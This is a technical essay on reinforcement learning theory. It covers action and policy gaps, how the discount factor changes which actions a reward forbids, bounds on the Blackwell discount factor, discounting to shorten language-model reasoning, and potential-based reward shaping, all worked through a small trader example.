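The action gap of a state is the difference between its best and second-best action values. It determines how accurate an estimate must be to identify the best action. Suppose a state has two actions and the estimate of each value is off by at most e. The estimates can rank the actions wrongly only if the gap is at most 2e, so choosing the action with the higher estimate loses at most 2e in action value. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes this trade-off, in which a larger gap makes a mistake less likely but increases the value it loses.

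They build on Farahmand's earlier work, which measures how common small gaps are. It assumes that, for some constants c and k, the probability of drawing a state with a positive gap of at most x is no more than c times xᵏ. With two actions and an error of e, the expected loss from one mistaken choice is then at most 2e × c(2e)ᵏ, which shrinks faster than e. If k = 1, for example, halving e cuts this bound to a quarter. Farahmand and colleagues use the same idea in training, where they weight each wrong choice by the gap so that the policy is most accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most value.

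A learned policy can therefore be nearly optimal while its value estimates are still wrong for many actions with small gaps. These errors are acceptable if the agent only has to perform well, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to identify the forbidden actions from its learned values.

Gaps are still central to the theory of learning. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning using Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2024) gives the first gap-based bounds on how much loss one family of Q-learning algorithms accumulates and how often they change policy. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that all positive gaps exceed some constant. Such a constant always exists on a finite grid of states, but it may shrink as the grid gets finer.

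### Making the gap wider

If small gaps cause mistakes, one remedy is to change the learning rule so that the learned gaps are larger. Bellemare and colleagues, who gave the cake example, point out that Q* gives the value of deviating only once. Their "consistent" Bellman update instead treats an action that leads straight back to the same state as one the agent will repeat. For the trader who waits at the Farm, the learned value of waiting falls from 2.43 to 0, and the gap grows from 0.27 to 2.7, which is the value lost by waiting forever. The update only applies to direct loops, though, so it doesn't help with a trader who walks back and forth between two villages.

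A second rule, which they adapt from Leemon Baird's advantage learning, works without loops. After each ordinary update, it subtracts α(V − Q) from the action's estimate, where V is the highest estimate in the state and α is at least 0 and below 1. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, cite the result that this eventually multiplies every gap by 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the trader's gaps of 1.7, 2.7 and 1 become 3.4, 5.4 and 2. The forbidden actions stay the same, but anyone applying a tolerance to the learned values has to double it too.

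Bellemare and colleagues tested the rules on 60 Atari games by changing one line of DQN, a deep learning agent. With advantage learning, the agent did significantly better on 37 games and worse on one. In a comparison with longer training, the median improvement was 8.4 per cent and the average 27 per cent. The idea has since spread to other kinds of algorithm. For example, *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) applies it to an actor-critic method, which trains a separate policy alongside the value estimates.

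It's less clear whether these rules treat ties correctly. Bellemare and colleagues call a rule optimality-preserving if the highest estimate in each state converges to V* and the estimate for every forbidden action stays below V*. This ensures that at least one permitted action keeps the value V*, but not that every tied action does, so a rule could satisfy the definition and still make some permitted actions look forbidden.

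Their "1-lazy" rule does this. It leaves an estimate unchanged if the ordinary update would raise it but not above the current best. Suppose both buyers at the Market pay 3, and the estimates start at 3 for the first and 0 for the second. The second should rise to 3, but that wouldn't exceed the first, so the rule leaves it at 0. The second sale then appears to have a gap of 3, although the two sales tie.

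Advantage learning keeps all ties in the long run, because multiplying a gap of zero leaves it at zero. Every rule that meets the conditions of Bellemare and colleagues' main theorem also keeps them. Those conditions allow a rule to lower the ordinary update by at most α(V − Q), for some fixed α below 1, and never to raise it. Once the state values are close to V*, the ordinary update gives a tied action a value close to V*. Each update then leaves the action's shortfall, V − Q, at most about α times what it was, so repeated updates shrink it to zero. This argument does not cover the 1-lazy rule, because its α is 1.

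Wider action gaps can slow learning. If the wrong action looks best early on, advantage learning lowers the estimated value of the right one. Zhang and colleagues show this on a chain of 11 states, where the best plan is to pass through penalties on the left to reach a large reward at the end. The ordinary Bellman update took 78 rounds to reach the optimal policy, while advantage learning took 138. Their version, which widens a gap only when it is small, took 113. The average gaps were 1.65 for the ordinary update, 163 for advantage learning and 15.7 for their version.

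Wider gaps also may not always be better for deep learning. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Schaul and colleagues, who found that training often changes which action looks best, and that these changes help the agent explore. Larger gaps could make such changes rarer. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from van Seijen and colleagues that large differences in gap size between states hurt performance.

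### The policy gap

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to using the action gap to measure how hard it is to learn the right policy. The action gap measures the value lost by departing from the best action "just once", but a learner that chooses the wrong action in a state usually repeats the mistake. Denis proposes the policy gap instead. For a given policy and state, this is the smallest difference in that state's value between the policy and any other deterministic policy that chooses a different action there.

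The action gap and the policy gap differ for the trader who can wait. At the Farm, waiting is the second-best action, so the action gap is 0.27. But a policy that always waits has value 0. The best stationary policy that doesn't travel sells at the Farm for 1, so the policy gap is 1.7. For an optimal policy, the policy gap is at least the action gap and at most the action gap divided by 1 − γ.

The policy gap is also the smallest tolerance at which an ε-optimal, stationary, deterministic policy can choose differently in that state. This holds only for deterministic policies. A random policy can differ from the optimal one by waiting one time in a million, which loses almost no value, so including random policies would reduce the smallest tolerance to zero. The policy gap is harder to compute than the ordinary gaps because it requires solving the MDP again for each alternative action, while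 the ordinary gaps all come from a single solution.

Denis tested how a small policy gap affects learning in an environment where the agent can stay near a small reward or travel a long way to a much larger one. The discount factor was just high enough to make travelling optimal. Denis used delayed Q-learning, which guarantees a near-optimal policy with high probability, and set its tolerance to 0.05. The policy gap averaged about 0.0005. In all five runs, after about 26 billion samples each, the agent settled for the small reward.

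With a slightly higher discount factor and a tolerance of 0.1, the policy gap averaged 0.0025 and all five runs found the large reward. The tolerance was still about 40 times the policy gap, so the guarantee would have allowed the agent to settle for the small reward here too.

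## How the discount factor changes the forbidden set

Whether the reward forbids travelling or selling at the Farm depends on γ. Travelling is worth 3γ and selling at once is worth 1, so the reward forbids travelling when γ is below 1/3 and selling when γ is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the two actions tie and neither is forbidden. The other two prohibitions hold at every γ, because selling at the Farm is always better than discarding the goods, and neither sale at the Market has later consequences to discount.

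The choice of γ can determine which actions the reward forbids, even when people make that choice without considering this effect. Denis remarks that researchers mostly set γ around 0.9 and typically give no reason. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) write in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that some applications use γ only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates.

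### Switching points

The trader has one switching point, at 1/3. Feinberg and He state as a well-known fact that every finite MDP has finitely many switching points, which split the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 into intervals. Inside each interval, the set of optimal policies stays the same, and therefore so does the forbidden set.

A policy's values solve a system of linear equations, one per state, in which γ appears only as a multiplier, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at any state is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. Since a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, the set of optimal ones can change only finitely many times as γ varies.

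The argument works only because the list of candidates is finite. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain that the argument fails for objectives that account for risk as well as expected reward, because the best discounted policy may then depend on how many steps have passed.

An action can become permitted at a switching point, but any action permitted just below or just above the point is also permitted there. Each gap is a continuous function of γ, so a gap that is zero all the way up to the switching point is also zero at the point. This property of the permitted sets is called upper hemicontinuity. Continuity also means that no action is forbidden only at an isolated γ. For example, an action with a positive gap at 0.9 also has a positive gap at every γ close enough to 0.9.

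Feinberg and He give a bound that helps to say how close is close enough. If γ moves from α to β, no optimal value changes by more than

|β − α| / (1 − the larger of α and β) × the largest optimal value in absolute terms.

For the trader, moving from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the values by at most (0.01/0.09) × 3, or about 0.33. A gap then changes by at most 0.33 × 1.91 + 0.01 × 3, or about 0.67. The trader's positive gaps at 0.9 are 1.7, 2.7 and 1, so all three prohibitions survive the move, and we know this without solving the problem again. (The bound is loose. The gap of selling at the Farm actually changes by 0.03.)

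Feinberg and He prove that if every state has the same optimal value at one discount factor, the optimal policies are the same at every discount factor, so there are no switching points. When all states have the same optimal value, it doesn't matter where an action leads, so the best actions are those with the highest immediate reward. That highest reward must be the same in every state, and an agent that always collects it can't do better at any γ.

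### Prohibitions that come and go

It would be natural to guess that raising γ moves the optimum once, from the quick option to the patient one. This is wrong. Suppose the trader can't travel, but can hand the goods to a dealer at the Farm instead of selling them for 1. The dealer pays nothing now and 5 one step later, and then the trader owes a penalty of 6 one step after that. The deal is worth 5γ − 6γ², and

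5γ − 6γ² − 1 = (3γ − 1)(1 − 2γ),

which is positive only when γ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3 the payment comes too late to be attractive, and above 1/2 the penalty counts for too much. So the reward forbids the deal at γ = 0.2, requires it at 0.4 and forbids it again at 0.6.

Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate in this way any number of times, at any discount factors we like. One option pays 1 at once and the other pays a stream of rewards. The value of the stream is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards, so choosing the switching points amounts to choosing where the polynomial equals 1. For switching points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their recipe gives the stream

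9/10, 25/24, −175/48, 125/24, −125/48.

The stream is the only permitted choice for γ between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and it is forbidden in the other three intervals. Someone who checked this reward at γ = 0.5 and 0.9 would find the stream forbidden both times, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it's also forbidden at 0.7. The margins are tiny, though. At γ = 0.7, the stream is worth only 0.004 more than the alternative.

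### How the size of a gap depends on γ

Between switching points, the gaps change even though the forbidden set stays the same. Suppose an agent can reach a goal after k steps, so that the goal is worth γᵏ now. Wasting one step reduces this to γᵏ⁺¹, a gap of γᵏ(1 − γ). For k = 10, the gap is 0.035 at γ = 0.9 and 0.009 at γ = 0.99. It is largest at γ = k/(k + 1), which is about 0.91 here. It is zero at γ = 1, where arrival time doesn't matter, and small at low γ, where the distant goal is worth little.

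Other mistakes behave differently as γ approaches 1:

| Mistake | Gap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasting one step, 10 steps from a goal worth 1 | γ¹⁰(1 − γ) | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Selling at the Farm | 3γ − 1 | 1.7 | 1.97 | 1.997 |
| Moving for good to a place that pays 1 per step instead of 2 | γ/(1 − γ) | 9 | 99 | 999 |

A high discount factor therefore makes permanent mistakes easy to detect and delays hard to detect. With the earlier elimination test and error bound, we can be sure of catching the wasted step at γ = 0.9 only after running updates until they change the values by less than about 0.0009. At γ = 0.99, the change has to be less than about 0.00002.

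### Prohibitions for every γ close to 1

When no γ is obviously right, we can ask which actions the reward forbids for all sufficiently patient agents. There are finitely many switching points, so the forbidden set stays the same above the last one. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The actions that the reward forbids above this number are its long-run prohibitions.

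For the trader, the Blackwell discount factor is 1/3, and the long-run prohibitions are the three we found at γ = 0.9. If we maximised the average reward per step instead, no actions would be forbidden. The trader's process always ends, so every policy averages 0 over an infinite future and is therefore optimal. Blackwell-optimal policies always maximise the average, but this example shows that a policy that maximises the average need not be Blackwell-optimal.

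It's easy to confuse the Blackwell discount factor with the point from which one particular policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier papers often did, and give an example with three choices. With names added, they are:

| Choice | Rewards | Value | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 1 | γ ≤ 1/4 or γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Large loan | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | 1/4 ≤ γ ≤ 1/2 |
| Small loan | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | γ = 3/4 only |

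Taking the cash is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. But the value of the small loan rises to exactly 1 at γ = 3/4 before falling, so the small loan is also optimal at that single point. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. A program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 might return the small loan, which is forbidden at every other discount factor.

### How close to 1 is close enough

If we knew the Blackwell discount factor, we could find the long-run prohibitions by solving one ordinary discounted problem with a higher γ, but that factor can be extremely close to 1. Suppose Denis's agent, from the experiment on policy gaps, can get ε per step by staying or 1 per step after walking H steps. Walking is better only if γᴴ > ε, so the threshold is ε^(1/H). With ε = 0.01, it is 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 steps and 0.995 for 1,000 steps. With the same ε and the commonly used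 γ = 0.9, every optimal policy avoids setting out if the better place is 44 or more steps away.

Nearly equal rewards can also push the threshold close to 1. If the Market paid 1.0001 instead of 3, the trader should travel only when γ is above about 0.9999. A bound on the threshold therefore has to depend on how precisely the rewards and probabilities are specified, as the earlier bounds on small gaps do.

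Grand-Clément and Petrik gave such a bound in 2023. Suppose there are S states, and all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator m, where the numerators of the rewards are at most R in size. Then the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / [2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N], with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2 S R m^(2S) 4^S.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, have a much better one. They write it in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. If the rewards are whole numbers of size at most W and the probabilities have the common denominator M, the interest rate at the Blackwell discount factor is at least

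1 / [4 W M^(S − 1) C],

where C is the number of ways to choose ⌊(S + 1)/2⌋ items from S + 1.

The 2023 bound comes from comparing every pair of policies, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough. After we clear the denominators, each comparison becomes a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients, and the threshold is a root of one of these polynomials. For the trader's choice at the Farm, the polynomial is 2 − ρ, whose root of 2 corresponds to γ = 1/3. Zhong and Ye's argument for ties near γ = 1 also works here. If no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, no positive root is below 1/(2H). The new comparisons give polynomials with a lower degree and smaller coefficients, which allows a smaller H.

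The difference is large even in the trader's world, which has three states if we count the end:

| Road to the Market | True Blackwell discount factor | Safe γ from the 2023 bound | Safe γ from the 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.333 | 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.986 |
| Safe with probability 0.8 | 0.417 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.9994 |

Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds the numbers in the 2023 column to 1. The new bound is usable here, but not for a 100-cell grid with a slippery floor, rewards of magnitude at most 1 and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. For that grid, it requires 1 − γ to be around 10⁻¹²⁹.

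Some of this pessimism is unavoidable. In a problem constructed by Allamigeon and colleagues, restated here in terms of maximising reward, an agent can rest for a reward of 0 or run a machine for a reward of 1. Each run has a one-in-ten chance of starting a fault, which does harm only if it then gets through nine more steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. If it fails at any step, the agent returns to the start. If it gets through them all, the agent loses 1 per step forever, a total discounted loss of about 1/(1 − γ). Each run therefore has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of leading straight to this loss, so the reward forbids running the machine only when the loss exceeds about 10¹⁰, which happens when γ is above roughly 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. At any lower γ, the reward requires the agent to keep running it. The general bound for a problem of this size requires 1 − γ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too cautious by a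 factor of a few thousand, far less than the factors in the 2023 column.

In problems without chance events and with rewards of bounded size, the distance from 1 can still shrink faster than any fixed power of the number of states, but not exponentially.

### Certifying a long-run prohibition

With γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, value iteration could need around 23 billion updates to guarantee that its error falls by a factor of ten. Linear programming works better here because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, the number of digits in their η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact methods can therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, although the arithmetic involves very long fractions. Getting enough data is harder, and I'd argue it's the main obstacle in practice. If we had to estimate the machine's chance of disaster by watching it run, we'd need billions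 of runs to tell 10⁻¹⁰ from zero, and the long-run prohibition depends on that difference.

 Measuring the ten steps separately would be far easier, but only for someone who already knew how the fault develops.

For a particular problem, we can often avoid the general bounds. We take a policy that is optimal at some γ, write the gap of every action as a function of γ, and check that no positive gap reaches zero between that γ and 1. The trader's positive gaps are 3γ − 1 for selling at the Farm, 3γ for discarding and 1 for selling cheap. All three stay positive above 1/3, so every optimal policy avoids these actions at every γ between 1/3 and 1. In larger problems the gaps are ratios of high-degree polynomials, and the check takes more work. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe an older method, a version of the simplex algorithm, that divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and finds a policy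 that stays optimal throughout each one. It has no guarantee on its running time, and in 2023 they knew of no available implementation.

### Using γ to shorten a language model's reasoning

A discount factor just below 1 can also be useful for breaking ties. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used one to train language models to reason more briefly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and models trained to solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning before the answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a correct answer after 100 tokens of reasoning ties with one after 1,000.

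Ayoub and colleagues analyse the tie-break for a fixed, finite class of policies and a limit of H steps. Let p be a policy's probability of success and L the average number of steps it takes when it succeeds. For γ close to 1, its expected discounted reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)],

with an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)². As γ approaches 1, differences in p dominate, and L matters only between policies with the same p. They prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy in the class has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts.

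The theorem describes the best behaviour among the policies a model can represent, not the forbidden actions of the underlying MDP. If every policy were available, one of them would write the correct answer to each question immediately, and any γ strictly between 0 and 1 would make the reward forbid all reasoning that the answer format didn't require. Real models need the reasoning because they can't represent that policy.

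If γ is too low, the model trades accuracy for brevity. Suppose one policy is right 91 per cent of the time after 200 tokens and another is right 90 per cent of the time after 150. The shorter one scores higher whenever γ is below about 0.9998.

In training, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, excluding the final answer. They did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the models sometimes dropped required tags or left zeros off long numbers. They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself, since a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. For each model and dataset, they considered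 the settings that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training and reported the one with the shortest responses.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting (%) | Accuracy with discounting (%) | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
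| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13 to 43 per cent shorter across all the tests. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K and MATH, where the figures average three training runs. The gains of about ten points on AMC 2023 are harder to interpret because the theorem doesn't predict them and the training data included problems from earlier years of the competition. Ayoub and colleagues also evened out the amount of text where discounted runs would otherwise have seen less, in some cases by letting the discounted model make more attempts, which might have helped it.

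A separate experiment varied the discount factor γ on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lower values reliably shortened the responses, but accuracy also fell once γ was too low.

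## Shaping and other changes to the reward

When rewards are rare, a learner can take a long time to find any, so designers often add smaller rewards for making progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which actions every optimal policy avoids.

The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

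Klassen reduces the problem to a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 by repeating these two steps and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the two steps together give −2, as they did before the shaping.

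### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general form of this repair. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and gives back the potential of each state it leaves. Their theorem is that the set of optimal policies stays the same, whatever Φ is.

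The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After T steps, the discounted total is

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potentials in between cancel. (The added reward is one of those that forbid nothing, with V = −Φ.) The term γᵀ Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from s by the same amount, Φ(s), and lowers every action value in s by Φ(s) too. The gaps are differences between these numbers, so they keep their exact sizes, and the forbidden set stays the same.

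For the trader at γ = 0.9, take a potential of 10 at the Market and 0 elsewhere:

| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q* | Shaped Q* | Gap under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | 0 | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Farm | sell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Farm | discard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Market | sell dear | 3 | −7 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| Market | sell cheap | 2 | −8 | 2 | −8 | 1 |

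The immediate reward for travelling is now 9, but the reward at the Market one step later is 10 lower, so travelling is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−7) = 2.7.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that going round in a loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise the theorem by saying that it earns none. With γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 earns 1 per step from the shaping, for a discounted total of 10. Every other policy also collects a discounted total of 10 from that state, so looping gives no advantage.

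If Φ equals V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s), which is minus its gap. The trader's five rewards become 0, −1.7, −2.7, 0 and −1, so the forbidden actions are the three with negative rewards. Choosing this Φ requires knowing V*, so in practice designers use a rough estimate. In a grid world where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

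The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful states. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains why the potential matters so much early on. Q-learning with shaped rewards makes the same updates as unshaped Q-learning whose initial value estimates are Φ(s). Bahrpeyma adds that the two learners behave identically only if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as greedy rules do.

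### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F(s, a, s′) does not have the potential form, then there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original one.

Suppose first that F depends on the action. Then two actions that lead from s to the same s′ can earn different shaping rewards. If the original reward slightly favours the action with the smaller shaping reward, adding F can make the other action better.

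If F depends only on the two states, fix a state z and let T(s) be the total discounted shaping reward for moving straight from s to z and staying there. If a detour through s′ always gave the same total, we would have T(s) = F(s, s′) + γ T(s′), which is the potential form with Φ = −T. So if F lacks that form, the totals for the direct route and the detour differ by some Δ > 0 for some s and s′. We can then build an environment where the agent has to choose between these two routes, and where the route with less shaping is better by Δ/2 under the original reward. Adding the shaping makes the other route better by Δ/2, which reverses the optimal choice.

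This is a result about shaping that must work in every environment. In a single known environment, many other changes are harmless. A fine of 5 for discarding the goods, for example, leaves the trader's forbidden set as it was. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. One way to write them is to choose any value V(s) for each state and any gap g(s, a) that is zero for the permitted actions and positive for the forbidden ones. The reward

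r′(s, a) = V(s) − g(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

then has exactly those values and gaps, by the same argument as for rewards that forbid nothing, where every g is zero. Every reward with the same forbidden set has this form. But using the formula requires knowing the transition probabilities and the forbidden actions in advance, whereas a designer can use a potential without knowing either.

### Near-optimal and soft-optimal policies

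Shaping lowers V*(s) and V^π(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so the gap between them stays the same for every policy π. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. For any tolerance ε stated as an amount of reward, the same policies are within ε of the optimum before and after shaping.

Shaping also preserves soft-optimal policies, which maximise reward plus a temperature-weighted bonus for randomness. The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, not the reward, so shaping again lowers every policy's total by Φ(s) and the same policy remains best. At the Market with a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal policy chooses each sale with probability proportional to e to the power of its action value. It sells dear with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. After shaping, the probability is e⁻⁷/(e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁸), which is the same number.

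*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses potential-based shaping with SAC, an algorithm that trains policies of this kind. It also notes that methods such as PPO usually add up rewards over several steps before each update, so the intermediate potentials cancel before they can affect learning.

Shaping can change which actions fall within a tolerance set as a percentage of V*, like those in the clinical work, because it changes V*. Raising V* can admit extra actions, as it did when we added 1 to every reward, and lowering it can exclude even the best action. With a tolerance of 25 per cent and Φ(Market) = 10, the two sales are worth −7 and −8 and the threshold is −5.25, so both are excluded. With Φ = V*, the potential that makes learning easiest, the shaped V* is zero everywhere, so any percentage tolerance is also zero. A percentage tolerance therefore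 has to be calculated from the original reward.

### When the potentials don't cancel

The shaping and the agent must use the same discount factor. Suppose the designer builds the trader's shaping for γ = 0.9, but the agent discounts at 0.2. The original reward forbids this agent to travel. With the shaping, travelling is worth 9 + 0.2 × (−7) = 7.6, against 1 for selling, so it goes from forbidden to optimal. In general, if the shaping uses γ₀ and the agent uses γ, we can split the added reward into two parts:

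γ₀ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₀ − γ) Φ(s′)

The first part is harmless. The second is a bonus for entering s′, which is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the Market.

Rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the same mistake with γ₀ = 1. At γ = 0.99, it has the same effect as a bonus of 1 for every step the agent spends in a state with a potential of 100. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models write the extra rewards, and the method doesn't ensure that they include the discount correction, so the paper claims no guarantee for these rewards.

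Episodes that end cause a similar problem. Suppose we split the trader's end state into "sold" and "discarded", and give "discarded" a potential of 4 and every other state 0. Discarding at the Farm now earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 immediately, which is more than the 2.7 from travelling. If the process continued forever, the "discarded" state would give a reward of −0.4 at every later step, and the discounted sum of these rewards would cancel the 3.6 exactly. But most programs stop at the end of the episode and leave those rewards out.

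If an episode ends after N steps, the term γᴺ Φ(s_N) is left over, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to finish. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Marek Grześ with analysing this case in 2017. His remedy is to set the potential to zero in the last state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies this remedy to training episodes that a program cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

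Giving all endings the same nonzero potential can change which actions are optimal when γ is below 1, because the potential is discounted more for later endings. If every ending has a potential of 20, selling at the Farm is worth 1 + 18 = 19 and travelling is worth 0.9 × (3 + 18) = 18.9.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can produce strange-looking rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) has an example in which an agent should fetch a coffee without breaking any decorations. The potential is −1 once the agent has the coffee, so breaking a decoration, which ends the episode, then earns a shaping reward of 1. This doesn't favor breaking decorations, because any other ending also earns 1, and waiting forever earns 0.1 per step, which has a discounted sum of 1 at γ = 0.9.

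Some designers deliberately give up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. With zero potentials at the end of an episode, an episode that fails to reach the goal has the same total return however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero potentials at the end so that the return is higher when the agent gets closer, even though this may change the optimal policy.

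A planner that looks only H steps ahead also has a leftover term, γᴴ Φ(s_H). Without shaping, a trader at the Farm who looks one step ahead will sell, just like one with a single step left. With Φ(Market) = 10, the same trader values travelling at 9 and selling at 1. The potential stands in for rewards beyond the planner's horizon, so a good one improves its choices, but a potential of −10 would stop the trader from travelling even if the Market paid 9. Setting the potential to zero at the planner's horizon restores the guarantee, but the potential then no longer improves the planner's choices.

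In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials that depend on actions. The added reward is γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The discounted sum of these rewards along a path is −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions and so change their ranking. If Φ(Farm, discard) = −5 and all other potentials are zero, discarding has a shaped action value of 5 instead of 0 and looks like the best action. To recover the original ranking, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to each action value before comparing actions. Gaps computed from the learned values need the same correction.

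Potentials may also change during training. Bahrpeyma states that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the one added when it entered. If a program updates Φ in between and subtracts the new value, they no longer cancel. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) cites proofs that potentials may also depend on the whole history.

### Scaling and constant offsets

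Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every value and every gap by c, so the forbidden set stays the same. A percentage tolerance can stay as it is, but an absolute tolerance has to be multiplied by c to keep its meaning. The temperature of a soft-optimal policy also has to be multiplied by c to keep the policy the same, because doubling the rewards at a fixed temperature has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature.

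Adding a constant to every reward can change the forbidden set if the constant isn't also added in the end state, as in the earlier examples of constant rewards. Suppose the designer charges the trader 2 per step to encourage speed. Selling at the Farm is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 and travelling is worth −2 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = −1.1, so travelling becomes forbidden. Any charge above about 1.89 would have this effect. Charging 2 per step in the end state as well would be potential-based shaping with Φ = 20 everywhere, which doesn't change the forbidden set.

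A constant bonus has the opposite effect, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delaying the end of the episode. If the trader can wait at the Farm and earns an extra 0.5 per step until the episode ends, travelling and selling at the high price is worth 2.7 + 0.95 = 3.65, but waiting forever is worth 5.

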